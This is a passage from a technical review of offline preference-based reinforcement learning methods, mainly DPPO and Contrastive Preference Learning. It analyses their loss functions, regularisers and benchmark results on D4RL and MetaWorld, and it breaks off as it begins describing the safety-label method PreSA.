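DPPO's preference predictor is a transformer trained on the human labels for 10,000 steps. The policy, a small network that outputs one action per state, then trains for a million steps on pairs without human labels, using the predictor's choice of winner for each pair. An and colleagues found that a version of the policy that sampled its actions from a distribution performed no differently.

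Because each segment can appear in many pairs, λ also determines which parts of the dataset the policy imitates. Suppose the predictor ranks all segments consistently. A segment that ranks above a fraction $q$ of the others wins a fraction $q$ of its comparisons and loses the rest. Early in training the policy is about equally far from every segment, so $p$ is about the same for all pairs. The net pull towards the segment is then proportional to

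$$q - \lambda(1-q),$$

which is positive when $q > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

| λ | Segments the policy moves away from | Pull of a middling segment, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worst half | 0% |
| 0.5 | Worst third | 25% |
| 0.1 | Worst 9% | 45% |
| 0 | None | 50% |

The balance shifts later in training, because comparisons that the predictor already gets right by a wide margin stop contributing. Suppose segment A is preferred to B and B is preferred to C, all in different states, and the policy's distance from a segment can't exceed 3.5. The best policy copies A and stays 3.5 away from C. Its distance from B is 1.75 at λ = 1, about 0.5 at λ = 0.5, and 0 at λ = 0.1.

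A low λ therefore weakens the distinction between good and middling behaviour. This should do little harm if most recordings are competent. That may be why 0.1 worked for the hand and the kitchen arm, whose recordings come largely from human demonstrations, though An and colleagues don't explain their choice. If most recordings are poor, a low λ makes the policy imitate poor behaviour.

### The smoothness term

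The predictor's training loss is the usual cross-entropy on the human labels plus the penalty that keeps predictions for overlapping segments close to 50%,

$$\nu\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat P[\sigma \succ \sigma'] - 0.5\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\hat P$ is the predicted probability and $\sigma'$ is a copy of $\sigma$ shifted along the same run. The size of the shift is random, with a standard deviation of 20 steps for segments of 100 steps, so about two thirds of the copies overlap the original by at least 80%. An and colleagues set the strength ν to 1.

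Without this term, the policy would receive labels that depended partly on where a segment happened to start.

The squared penalty mostly affects sudden changes. A prediction of 0.88 for an overlapping pair incurs a penalty of 0.144, whereas a prediction of 0.55 incurs only 0.0025. If the log-odds add up along a run, ten successive shifts at 0.55 also give a prediction of 0.88 between the first segment and the last, but with a total penalty of only 0.025. The predictor can therefore still learn that a run gradually gets better.

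The smoothness term works poorly when an important event is sudden. If the arm drops the drawer handle in the last 10 steps of a segment, a copy that starts 20 steps earlier ends before the mistake. A person would prefer the copy, but the smoothness term pulls the prediction towards 50%. The human labels rarely correct this, because labellers compare segments from different runs.

The smoothness term affects only the labels that the policy receives, so it does not change the invariance of the distance score. It also does not make up for the information lost when the algorithm turns probabilities into winners and losers. An and colleagues name two limitations of DPPO. It does not model errors in the human labels, and it ignores the predictor's confidence, which they left out because the results were already strong.

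*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) labels unlabelled pairs without training a predictor. It starts from only 10 labelled pairs and represents each segment using a network pretrained on videos. It then matches unlabelled segments to labelled ones by optimal transport, which finds the matching between two collections with the lowest total cost, and carries the labels over. The method drops pairs with weak evidence, whereas DPPO trains on pairs whose predicted preference is close to 50/50 as if the label were certain. The video-based method then fits a summed reward to the remaining labels, so the drift of the distance score doesn't arise, though the reward keeps its own ambiguities.

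### Results with human labels

An and colleagues tested DPPO on ten D4RL datasets with 100 to 500 human comparisons each. They used public labels for six datasets and collected new ones for the HalfCheetah runner and the kitchen arm, rating the HalfCheetah segments themselves. They told raters what to look for, such as moving forward as far as possible and, between two equally fast runners, staggering less.

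Each method was trained with five random seeds, and each resulting policy was measured over ten runs in the simulator. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100.

The main baseline was Preference Transformer, a 2023 method that trains a transformer reward model on the comparisons. An and colleagues combined it with two offline reinforcement learning algorithms, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL). For reference, they also ran both algorithms on the true rewards. In the dataset names, "medium-replay" means recordings from the training of a mediocre agent, and "medium-expert" means a mixture of mediocre and expert runs.

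| Dataset | DPPO | Learned reward + IQL | Learned reward + CQL | True reward + IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 40.8 | 42.3 | 27.1 | 44.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 73.2 | 59.7 | 49.1 | 100.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 50.9 | 43.3 | 52.8 | 74.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 92.6 | 83.6 | 77.1 | 85.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 107.2 | 67.8 | 89.2 | 84.1 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.6 | 109.8 | 77.7 | 107.5 |
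| **Average, walking robots (Gym)** | **78.8** | **67.8** | **62.2** | **82.7** |
| Pen, human | 76.3 | 53.0 | 31.6 | 53.8 |
| Pen, cloned | 75.1 | 42.9 | 18.3 | 51.3 |
| **Average, robotic hand (Adroit pen)** | **75.7** | **48.0** | **25.0** | **52.6** |
| Kitchen, mixed | 52.5 | 48.0 | 12.3 | 50.6 |
| Kitchen, partial | 49.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 | 58.8 |
| **Average, Kitchen** | **51.0** | **44.1** | **13.2** | **54.7** |

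DPPO had the highest average of the preference-based methods in all three groups, though it was slightly behind one of the baselines on three of the six walking datasets. About four fifths of its lead over IQL with a learned reward comes from Hopper, the one-legged robot. Part of DPPO's advantage there is that it seldom fails badly. Its standard deviation across seeds on Hopper was about 5 points, compared with 26 and 32 for IQL with a learned reward.

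The result on the robotic hand is the most surprising, because DPPO beat both algorithms that had the true rewards. An and colleagues suggest that learning values is hard with 24 action components, compared with 3 to 9 in the other tasks. Another possible explanation is that DPPO starts out by imitating nearly everything at λ = 0.1, and the dataset contains human demonstrations, which are worth imitating. Plain behaviour cloning on all the recordings would help test this, but their tables don't include it.

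The reported results include behaviour cloning on the 10% of runs with the highest learned rewards. It did poorly on the pen datasets, with returns of 19.4 and 37.4. On Kitchen, it scored 40.9 on the mixed dataset and 53.4 on the partial one, where DPPO scored 49.4. The partial Kitchen result contradicts the accompanying claim that DPPO outperforms the cloning baselines on every task.

An and colleagues left out D4RL's ant maze, a popular test, because of a bug. Each recorded run has a new random goal, but the simulator always uses the same one. After they fixed the simulator, all three existing algorithms they tried scored below 15.

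### How much the regularisers contribute

An and colleagues ablated λ and ν on one dataset, Hopper medium-replay, with λ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and ν at 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. They conclude that both regularisers are crucial for high performance and that DPPO tolerates a considerable range of strengths for each.

The experiment supports some down-weighting on this dataset, but it doesn't include λ = 0, so it doesn't show whether pushing away from rejected segments achieves anything beyond imitating the predicted winners. It also doesn't include λ = 0.1, the value used for the hand and the kitchen. The paper gives an example from a Walker dataset in which DPPO avoids the rejected behaviour and behaviour cloning copies it, but the example has only two segments, so it is weak evidence that the push helps.

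The smoothness term is easier to assess because it can also improve a reward model. Adding it raised the score of IQL with a learned reward from 44.1 to 49.4 on Kitchen, compared with 51.0 for DPPO, so most of DPPO's lead there disappears when the baseline has the same term. (The paper gives the improved baseline exactly the same mean and standard deviation on both Kitchen datasets, which could be a copying error.) On the pen tasks, the same baseline rose only from 48.0 to 51.8, still far below DPPO's 75.7. The term made little difference to CQL with a learned reward, which gained half a point on the pen tasks and lost 1.5 on Kitchen.

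An and colleagues also varied the number of labels from 100 to 500 on Hopper medium-replay and from 10 to 100 on Hopper medium-expert. DPPO beat IQL trained on a learned reward at every number of labels. With 200 labels on medium-replay, the IQL baseline learned to stand still.

Another test replaced the human raters with a scripted one that always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. DPPO again had the best average, and its results were similar to those with human labels. CQL with a learned reward did much worse than it had with human labels. The DPPO paper takes this as evidence that human and scripted preferences differ, so a ranking of methods from one kind of rater may not hold for the other.

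### A small trial on a language model

An and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-1.3b, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. A predictor with 350 million parameters learned from 161,000 human comparisons of how helpful and harmless answers were. They then compared DPPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same predictor for both.

In this experiment, a penalty on the KL divergence replaced λ. The KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. Down-weighting with λ penalises distance from the segments in a comparison, so it depends on what the pair contains. The KL penalty applies wherever the model's probabilities change, and it would still oppose a move away from a bad answer if the original model often gave that answer.

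| | PPO | DPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted reward | 4.335 | 4.515 |
| KL divergence from original model | 0.0091 | 0.0083 |
| Human win rate against original model | 66.7% | 69.7% |

Three workers judged each of 300 comparisons with the original model, and the majority decided. The win rates correspond to about 209 wins for DPPO and 200 for PPO, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial shows that the approach can work on a language model at a small scale but provides no evidence about λ.

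### Later comparisons

In 2026, Yang and colleagues compared DPPO with newer methods, mostly on the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robotics tasks. They largely avoided D4RL because offline algorithms tend to learn reasonable policies from some datasets even when the rewards are wrong, a tendency called the survival instinct. A good score on such a dataset may be weak evidence of how well a method used its labels.

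The recordings came from an exploration algorithm that seeks out unfamiliar states and receives no task reward. Each of the four domains had 5,000 runs of 1,000 steps. For each task, a simulated rater compared 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments. It declared a tie when the returns were close, except in the PointMass maze.

The comparison included OPPO (from *Beyond Reward*) and three methods that learn a reward model: LiRE, CLARIFY and OPRL. Yang and colleagues' own method, FB-PbRL, first learns from the unlabelled recordings which states tend to follow which, then uses the pairwise comparisons to identify the task. The table gives the average return over four tasks in each domain, out of a maximum of 1,000.

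| Domain | DPPO | OPPO | LiRE | CLARIFY | OPRL | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202 | 251 | 313 | 272 | 276 | 622 |
| Walker | 242 | 247 | 233 | 249 | 254 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 309 | 569 | 379 | 603 | 631 | 847 |
| PointMass | 16 | 24 | 102 | 318 | 338 | 571 |

DPPO came last in three domains and second to last in Walker. The paper lists OPPO's Cheetah average as 200.9, which would put OPPO just below DPPO, but OPPO's four Cheetah task results average 250.7.

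Differences in the set-up account for part of the gap. CLARIFY and OPRL could choose which pairs the rater labelled, while DPPO had to use a fixed set. Yang and colleagues also ran DPPO with λ = 0.1 throughout, although An and colleagues had used 0.5 for their walking robots. An and colleagues' published code takes both λ and ν as settings for each run, so whoever runs the method chooses their values.

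λ = 0.1 looks like a poor choice for these recordings. Nearly all the behaviour is aimless, and the preferred segment is often just the less aimless of the two. By the earlier calculation, DPPO initially pulls the policy towards all but the worst 9% of this behaviour. A higher λ would exclude more of the bad behaviour, but it would also initially push the policy harder towards actions that the recordings don't contain. Nobody has reported which effect matters more on this kind of data. The setting seems to be only part of the explanation, because all five older methods finished within 22 points of each other on Walker.

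FB-PbRL also uses a contrastive loss, so learning from differences between segments does not by itself explain DPPO's low scores. FB-PbRL's loss compares directions in a learned representation, and the similarity between two directions lies between −1 and 1. The gap between two scores therefore can't exceed 2, so the loss can't keep pushing the policy away from the rejected segment without limit, as it can with the distance score. FB-PbRL also learns how actions lead to later states, so its policy can combine useful parts of different runs. DPPO has no such model, and its policy can only move towards or away from the action recorded in each state.

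The ranking was less one-sided on manipulation tasks with human labels. On the pen dataset with human demonstrations, DPPO scored 76.3 and FB-PbRL 70.2, with overlapping spreads. On the cloned pen dataset, FB-PbRL scored 89.0 and DPPO 75.1. Yang and colleagues copied both DPPO figures from the 2023 paper, but they ran DPPO themselves on a MetaWorld task in which an arm presses a button from above, using 200 human comparisons of 25-step segments. DPPO succeeded in 50.4% of attempts, LiRE in 70.0% and FB-PbRL in 71.2%.

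## Log-probabilities as scores in Contrastive Preference Learning

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), by Hejna and colleagues, scores a segment by the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the recorded actions. This score depends only on the policy, as DPPO's distance score does, but unlike DPPO's it is derived from an account of how people judge, the regret model.

### From optimal advantage to log-probability

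The derivation uses *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. It looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\Big].$$

A rare action has a very negative log-probability, so taking it earns a large bonus. The temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus relative to the reward.

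Because of the bonus, the best policy no longer always takes the action with the highest value. It takes better actions exponentially more often:

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q^*(s,a')/\alpha}}.$$

The value of the state, including future bonuses, is $V^*(s) = \alpha\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q^*(s,a')/\alpha}$. The denominator is therefore $e^{V^*(s)/\alpha}$, and the fraction simplifies to $e^{(Q^*-V^*)/\alpha}$, which is $e^{A^*/\alpha}$. Taking logarithms gives

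$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a|s).$$

Suppose the robot arm can grasp the drawer handle, which is worth 1, or miss it, which is worth 0, and $\alpha = 1$. The value of the state is $\log(e^1 + e^0) \approx 1.313$, so the advantages are about −0.313 for grasping and −1.313 for missing. The best policy grasps with probability of about 0.73 and misses with probability of about 0.27, and the logarithms of these probabilities equal the advantages. In ordinary reinforcement learning, grasping would have an advantage of exactly 0. At $\alpha = 0.1$ its advantage is also close to 0, because the policy then grasps the handle more than 99.99% of the time.

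Putting this into the regret model turns the score of a segment into

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t\,\alpha\log\pi(a_t|s_t).$$

CPL adjusts the policy until these scores predict the raters' answers. It needs no reward model and no value estimates.

A network could also learn the advantages directly from the same comparisons, but its outputs would be valid only if they satisfied $\sum_a e^{A(s,a)/\alpha} = 1$ in every state. For continuous actions the sum becomes an integral, and the condition is impractical to enforce on a large network. A policy network always satisfies it because its probabilities add up to 1.

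### What normalisation fixes

The requirement that action probabilities sum to 1 also removes one form of shift invariance. Adding a nonzero constant $c$ to the log-probability of every action in a state multiplies all the probabilities by $e^c$, which violates this requirement. The distances in DPPO have no such constraint, so a policy can be far from every recorded action at once.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited comparisons if raters err as the regret model predicts. The core of the argument compares two segments that are identical except for the last action, $a$ in one and $a'$ in the other. If the policy correctly predicts the raters' choices between them, the difference between the two actions' log-probabilities is correct, and therefore so is the ratio $\pi(a|s)/\pi(a'|s)$. With enough comparisons, this holds for every pair of actions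 in the state. Only one set of probabilities has the correct ratios and adds up to 1, so the policy must be the optimal one.

The published proof sums over all possible last actions of a segment, a step that as written is valid only if $\gamma = 1$. The theorem still holds with discounting, because comparing segments that differ only in the last action gives the same result. Both arguments need comparisons that cover every action in every state.

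CPL also guarantees, for any amount of data, that its log-probabilities multiplied by $\alpha$ are the optimal advantages for *some* reward function. This guarantee is weak because it holds for every policy that gives each action some probability. Any such policy is optimal if the reward for each action is $\alpha$ times the policy's own log-probability of that action. For example, a policy that usually makes an arm knock over the drawer is optimal for a reward that favours doing so.

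### Probability can move to unseen actions

With finite data, some actions never appear in the comparisons, and the policy can move probability to them. Hejna and colleagues show this by writing CPL as a logistic regression. Arrange the log-probabilities of all state-action pairs in one long list, $\log\pi$. Each comparison $i$ then has a vector $x_i$ with an entry of $\gamma^t$ for each step of the preferred segment, $-\gamma^t$ for each step of the rejected one, and 0 everywhere else. The difference between the scores is

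$$S(\sigma^+) - S(\sigma^-) = \alpha\, x_i^\top\log\pi.$$

These vectors form the rows of a matrix $X$. Any change $u$ to the log-probabilities with $Xu = 0$ leaves every prediction unchanged, and the set of all such changes is the *null space* of $X$. If there are more state-action pairs than comparisons, the null space contains nonzero changes. One of the paper's datasets has 10,000 comparisons between 20,000 segments of 64 steps. That is 1.28 million recorded steps, or 128 per comparison, not counting actions that are absent from the recordings.

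The new log-probabilities must still belong to a valid policy. If a change lowers the probabilities of the recorded actions in a state, an unseen action can take the remaining probability. The unseen action's entry is 0 in every comparison vector, so the loss does not depend on its probability.

The paper's smallest example has one state and three actions. The dataset compares only the first two, and each wins half the time. Every comparison vector is $(1, -1, 0)$ or its negative, so the loss depends only on the ratio of the first two probabilities. Policies with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both have the lowest possible loss, 0.693 per comparison, although the second takes the unseen action 80% of the time.

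The problem is worse if all the labels agree. Suppose the first action wins every comparison with the second, and $\alpha = 1$. A policy with probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0) has a loss of 0.105. A policy with probabilities (0.1, 0.000001, 0.9) has a loss of 0.00001, because the first action is 100,000 times as likely as the second. Yet this policy takes the third action, which no rater has judged, 90% of the time.

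A neural network is less flexible than a table with a separate probability for every state and action, since its outputs in similar states tend to change together. This may prevent many of the changes in the null space, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to the recorded actions.

### Down-weighting the rejected segment

Hejna and colleagues borrow DPPO's remedy and multiply the rejected segment's score by λ. The loss for one comparison becomes

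$$L_\lambda = \log\Big(1 + e^{\lambda S(\sigma^-) - S(\sigma^+)}\Big).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and λ = 0.5, the tie in the three-action example disappears.

| Probabilities of the three actions | Loss without λ | Loss at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 | 0.881 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.693 | 1.426 |

Both losses rise, but the loss rises more for the policy that favours the unseen action. The paper's MetaWorld experiments use $\alpha = 0.1$, which would give losses of 0.711 and 0.752. The penalty per step is then small, but it adds up over a 64-step segment.

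Proposition 2 gives the formal support for λ. It fixes a policy and considers two comparisons that have the same loss without λ. With λ, the loss is lower for the comparison whose preferred segment has the higher log-probability under the policy. This follows because equal losses without λ mean equal differences in score, so both segments in the other comparison must have lower log-probabilities by the same amount $\delta$. With λ, this shift multiplies the exponential in the loss by $e^{\alpha\delta(1-\lambda)}$, which is greater than 1.

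During training, however, the comparisons stay fixed and the policy changes. The same algebra applies to two policies if they have equal losses on every comparison and one gives both segments in each pair higher log-probabilities. This covers the tie in the table, but it does not show which policy has the lowest loss overall. The proposition therefore does not support the paper's claim that the minimum of the regularised loss puts more weight on recorded actions.

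In the example with unanimous labels, at λ = 0.5, the policy that takes the unseen action 90% of the time has a loss of 0.010, while the policy that takes the preferred action 90% of the time has a loss of 0.301. The first policy still has the lower loss because it almost never takes the rejected action. In a state that only the rejected segment visits, the loss falls as the probability of the recorded action falls, for any λ above 0, so the best policy there puts all its probability on unseen actions. As with DPPO, down-weighting therefore protects mainly the states where the comparisons contain behaviour to imitate.

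Down-weighting also distorts the fit where the data are good. Suppose a state has only two actions, the first wins three comparisons out of four, and $\alpha = 1$. Without λ, CPL gives the first action a probability of 0.75, which matches the labels. The fitted probability is about 0.77 at λ = 0.5 and about 0.70 at λ = 0. So with λ below 1, CPL generally doesn't recover the optimal policy, even from unlimited comparisons. The distortion is modest in this example, and a designer with little data may accept it to get fewer unseen actions.

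### Squared distances and overshooting

Continuous actions need a probability density. Hejna and colleagues use Gaussian policies, and in MetaWorld they fix the variance and compute the log-probability as

$$\log\pi(a|s) = -\lVert \pi(s) - a\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the action at the centre of the Gaussian. Up to a constant, this is the log-density of a Gaussian with a variance of one half in each component. CPL's score is then a sum of negative squared distances, while DPPO uses the mean of the plain distances. The paper does not analyse what follows from this. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are independent ones based on its formula.

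Suppose both segments are one step from the same state. Let $a^+$ be the preferred action, $a^-$ the rejected one and $x$ the policy's action. With $\alpha = 1$, the difference between the scores is

$$\lVert x-a^-\rVert^2 - \lVert x-a^+\rVert^2 = 2x\cdot(a^+-a^-) + \lVert a^-\rVert^2 - \lVert a^+\rVert^2.$$

The squares of $x$ cancel, so the difference is linear in $x$. It grows without limit as the policy moves in the direction from the rejected action to the preferred one, and the loss keeps falling. Under plain distance, all actions beyond the preferred one on this line give the same loss as it does, whereas under squared distance they give a lower loss. This happens even though the Gaussian is properly normalised, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two recorded actions' densities. Far beyond the preferred action, both densities are tiny, but the preferred action's is many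 times larger.

With λ, the policy has to minimise $\lVert x-a^+\rVert^2 - \lambda\lVert x-a^-\rVert^2$. For λ below 1, the squares of $x$ no longer cancel, and setting the derivative to zero gives a single best action:

$$x = \frac{a^+ - \lambda a^-}{1-\lambda} = a^+ + \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(a^+-a^-).$$

The best action overshoots the preferred one by $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ times the gap between the two recorded actions. The overshoot is a ninth of the gap at λ = 0.1, the whole gap at λ = 0.5, and three times the gap at λ = 0.75. Under plain distance, the preferred action is itself the best action for any λ below 1.

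The table shows the losses when the preferred action is 1 and the rejected action is 0.

| Policy's action $x$ | Loss without λ | Loss at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.313 | 1.313 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.474 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 3.530 |

At λ = 0.5, an action of 3 has the same loss as the preferred action. The regulariser stops the policy from drifting away indefinitely, but it doesn't bring the policy back to the action the rater preferred.

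A real network has to fit many comparisons in similar states. Early in training, when all predictions are close to 50%, the comparisons have about equal weight. If preferred and rejected steps are equally common in a group of similar states, the best action then overshoots the mean preferred action by $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ times the gap between the mean preferred and mean rejected actions. Many actions in a 64-step segment probably have little to do with which segment wins, so the two means may be close together. If they are 0.30 and 0.25, for example, the best action at λ = 0.5 is 0.35. Such a small step beyond the preferred behaviour may help if moving further in the same direction continues to improve behaviour.

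The overshoot grows where rejected steps are more common than preferred ones. If the ratio of rejected to preferred steps exceeds $1/\lambda$ (two to one at $\lambda = 0.5$), the push outweighs the pull at every distance and no best action exists. The extreme case is a state that appears only in rejected segments.

Limiting each action component to between −1 and 1 bounds the drift here too. Without λ, the policy in the shared state sets every component on which the two actions differ to one of its limits, however small the difference. If the preferred clip moves the gripper sideways by 0.01 and the rejected one by 0, the best action moves it by 1. With λ, the best action is the overshooting action with each component cut off at its limit. For λ = 0.5 and a rejected action of 0, a preferred action of 0.2 gives a best action of 0.4, so the arm may push twice as hard as in the rater's preferred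 clip. A preferred action of 0.8 would give 1.6, which the limit reduces to 1.

Squared distance has one advantage at the start of training. The push away from a rejected action is proportional to the distance from it, so it is zero for a policy that copies the action exactly. Under plain distance, the push is nearly at full strength as soon as the policy deviates at all. CPL usually starts from a policy trained by behaviour cloning, which is already close to many recorded actions, so the first pushes are small under squared distance.

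### Tests with simulated regret labels

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six MetaWorld tasks, including opening a drawer. They trained policies to roughly 50% success, added noise to the actions, and recorded 2,500 runs per task. These runs succeeded between 16% and 60% of the time. The researchers cut 64-step segments from them and labelled pairs by regret, which they estimated with a separate oracle agent that had reached 100% success.

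Contrastive Preference Learning estimated a segment's regret by combining its summed rewards with the oracle's values for the first and last states. Other methods should in theory have given the same answers but did not agree well in practice. One of them used $\alpha\log\pi$ from the oracle, relying on the same identity as CPL. The disagreement suggests that log-probabilities and estimated regret can differ considerably for trained networks, though it doesn't refute the identity, since the oracle was only approximately optimal.

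The researchers built two kinds of dataset. The dense one had 2,500 segments and a label for every possible pair, about 3.1 million in all. The sparse one had 20,000 segments and 10,000 labels, with each segment appearing in one pair. They trained from the simulator's state and also from 64 by 64 pixel images.

The main baseline, P-IQL, fits a summed reward to the comparisons and then applies implicit Q-learning. In principle, regret labels should not put it at a disadvantage, because optimal advantages also work as rewards. A second baseline imitates all segments and then only the preferred ones. A third, PPO, learns from a reward model and collects 3.84 million extra steps in the simulator. The table averages the success rates over the six tasks.

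| Data | CPL | P-IQL | Imitating preferred segments | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, dense labels | 66.6% | 56.2% | 51.3% | 59.9% |
| State, sparse labels | 67.9% | 63.1% | 51.4% | 59.6% |
| Images, dense labels | 64.5% | 61.5% | 53.3% | – |
| Images, sparse labels | 65.4% | 64.9% | 53.9% | – |

CPL clearly outperforms P-IQL when learning from the state but only slightly when learning from images, and the two are practically equal when learning from images with sparse labels. CPL also does better than imitating the best 5% or 10% of runs by true reward, which gives about 48%, so it must be learning something from the rejected segments, or from the relative quality of segments, that plain imitation misses.

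These figures are the peaks of the learning curves. To produce each curve, the researchers tested the policy in the simulator at regular intervals and averaged the results over eight neighbouring checkpoints, then over random seeds. They reported the peak because supervised methods such as CPL can overfit if training continues for too long. This assumes that one can stop training at the right moment, which is difficult in a truly offline setting where nobody can test the policy.

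With 5,000 segments, raising the number of comparisons per segment from 2 to 16 improved CPL's results on every task except plate sliding. P-IQL benefited less and sometimes got worse, apparently because its reward model, tuned for 2 comparisons per segment, no longer fitted the labels. The reward model's loss on the door-opening task rose from almost zero to about 0.16. Better tuning of P-IQL might reduce CPL's lead on dense data, though needing that tuning is a disadvantage of P-IQL.

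CPL also has fewer parameters and trains faster than P-IQL because it does not learn a value function. When learning from images, it trained 2.1 million parameters in 10.2 hours, while P-IQL needed 9.6 million parameters and 16.5 hours for the same number of training steps. *Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset* later adapted CPL to recordings with sparse rewards, because value functions learned from such data can be too optimistic about situations that the recordings rarely cover.

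### What the regularisers contribute

The main version of CPL used λ = 0.5, $\alpha = 0.1$ and no discounting. In the state-based experiments, behaviour cloning took up the first 200,000 of 500,000 training steps, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On the drawer task, the researchers tried λ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and found all three worked reasonably well, though better tuning would have raised the results. They didn't test λ = 1, which removes the down-weighting, in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much CPL depends on down-weighting. Behaviour cloning alone might keep the policy near the data.

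They also tried two other ways to keep the policy near the recordings. The first drops λ and adds a behaviour cloning term:

$$L - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a|s)\big].$$

This term rewards the policy for giving recorded actions a high probability, including those in rejected segments. It keeps pulling the policy towards those actions even when a comparison becomes certain and the push away from the rejected segment fades. In a state that only rejected segments visit, the policy therefore settles at a finite distance from the recorded action. This variant handles such states better than λ does, but it also trains the policy to imitate behaviour that raters rejected.

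The other variant replaces $\log\pi(a|s)$ with $\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}$, where $\mu$ is a policy trained by behaviour cloning. It corresponds to KL-constrained reinforcement learning, which penalises the agent for departing from $\mu$. The paper combined it with λ = 0.75.

With a fixed variance, the reference policy has less effect than one might expect. If $m$ is the action that $\mu$ would take, the log-ratio is

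$$-\lVert x-a\rVert^2 + \lVert m-a\rVert^2,$$

and the second term doesn't depend on the policy being trained. It changes how much weight each comparison has, but for a single comparison in a shared state the best action stays where it was. At λ = 0.75 that action still overshoots by three times the gap. The reference policy enters through the assumption about how raters judge, and the loss contains no separate penalty for moving away from it.

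Hejna and colleagues report that down-weighting performed best overall and that the KL variant still worked in many settings. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the regulariser's form, because each variant had its own regularisation strength and the KL variant also kept λ.

### CPL and DPPO on the same human labels

The D4RL experiments come close to a direct comparison of CPL's score with DPPO's. For these, Hejna and colleagues reused An and colleagues' code, including the preference predictor and its settings. They replaced the loss and made the policy probabilistic, with a learned variance for each action component. They set λ to 0.5, the value DPPO used for its walking robots, and left out the initial behaviour cloning. The labels were the same public human comparisons, 100 or 500 per dataset.

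Both papers also ran Preference Transformer with implicit Q-learning as a baseline. The table gives returns on the same scale as DPPO's earlier results.

| Dataset | CPL | DPPO | Baseline in the CPL paper | Baseline in the DPPO paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 109.2 | 108.6 | 110.2 | 109.8 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 48.3 | 50.9 | 76.6 | 43.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 109.1 | 107.2 | 86.7 | 67.8 |
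| Hopper, medium-replay | 72.4 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 59.7 |
| **Average** | **84.8** | **85.0** | **88.1** | **70.2** |

CPL and DPPO score almost the same. On three of the four datasets, the difference between them is no larger than the spread across random seeds for at least one of the two methods. On Walker medium-expert, the difference exceeds both spreads but is only 0.6 points. The reward-learning baseline differs by 18 points between the two papers, so both direct methods look much better than learning a reward when compared with the DPPO paper's baseline, but slightly worse on average when compared with the CPL paper's.

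The baseline's poor results in the DPPO paper varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 40 points on Walker medium-replay. Hejna and colleagues reported the peak of the averaged learning curve here too, which may have raised their figures for both the baseline and CPL. Neither paper's results settle whether direct methods are better on these datasets.

Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL did poorly on Walker medium-replay because one person had labelled those pairs using rules planned in advance, which may not follow the regret model. But DPPO, which doesn't assume the regret model, did equally poorly there. Something the two methods share, such as the preference predictor or the lack of any model of later consequences, seems a more likely cause. Relabelling the recordings with the predictor also means the experiment tests the regret model only indirectly.

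The two scores perform similarly on these four datasets, even though they differ in several ways. DPPO averages over the steps of a segment, while CPL sums over them and multiplies by $\alpha = 0.2$. For segments of 100 steps, that is equivalent to multiplying the mean by 20, so CPL's push away from the rejected segment should fade much sooner. CPL can also reduce its loss by shrinking the learned variance. Halving the standard deviation quadruples the difference in log-probability between a near action and a far one, so the policy can fit the labels better without changing its typical action.

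### Adding safety labels

A preferred clip can still be unsafe, for instance if a car gets through a junction quickly by cutting off another one. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, extend the KL variant of CPL to datasets in which each segment also has a label for safe or unsafe. Their method, PreSA, gives each segment a score

$$\psi(\sigma) = \sum_t\gamma^t\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)},$$

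where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and subtracts the average score over the data, $z$. The logistic function of $\psi(\sigma) - z$ is the predicted probability that the segment is safe. PreSA minimises CPL's loss on the preferences while requiring the average probability of the correct safety label to be at least $\delta$. A multiplier, which training adjusts along with the policy, increases the weight of the safety term when the policy violates this requirement.

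Safety labels are absolute judgements, but they remove only part of the shift invariance. They fix the scores of different pairs relative to one another, but not the overall level. Raising both scores in one pair by the same amount leaves the preference loss unchanged but raises the predicted safety of both segments, which the safety term penalises if they are unsafe. Raising every segment's score by the same amount also raises the average $z$, so predicted safety doesn't change.

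The tests with simulated labels used 10,000 pairs per task, taken from simulated robots and driving. The simulated raters preferred the segment with the higher summed reward, not the one with lower regret. Gong and colleagues justify this by arguing that the optimal advantage is a reshaped version of a dense reward and leads to the same policy. The table compares PreSA with a method that learns models of reward and cost, then optimises a policy under a safety constraint. A cost below 1 counts as safe.

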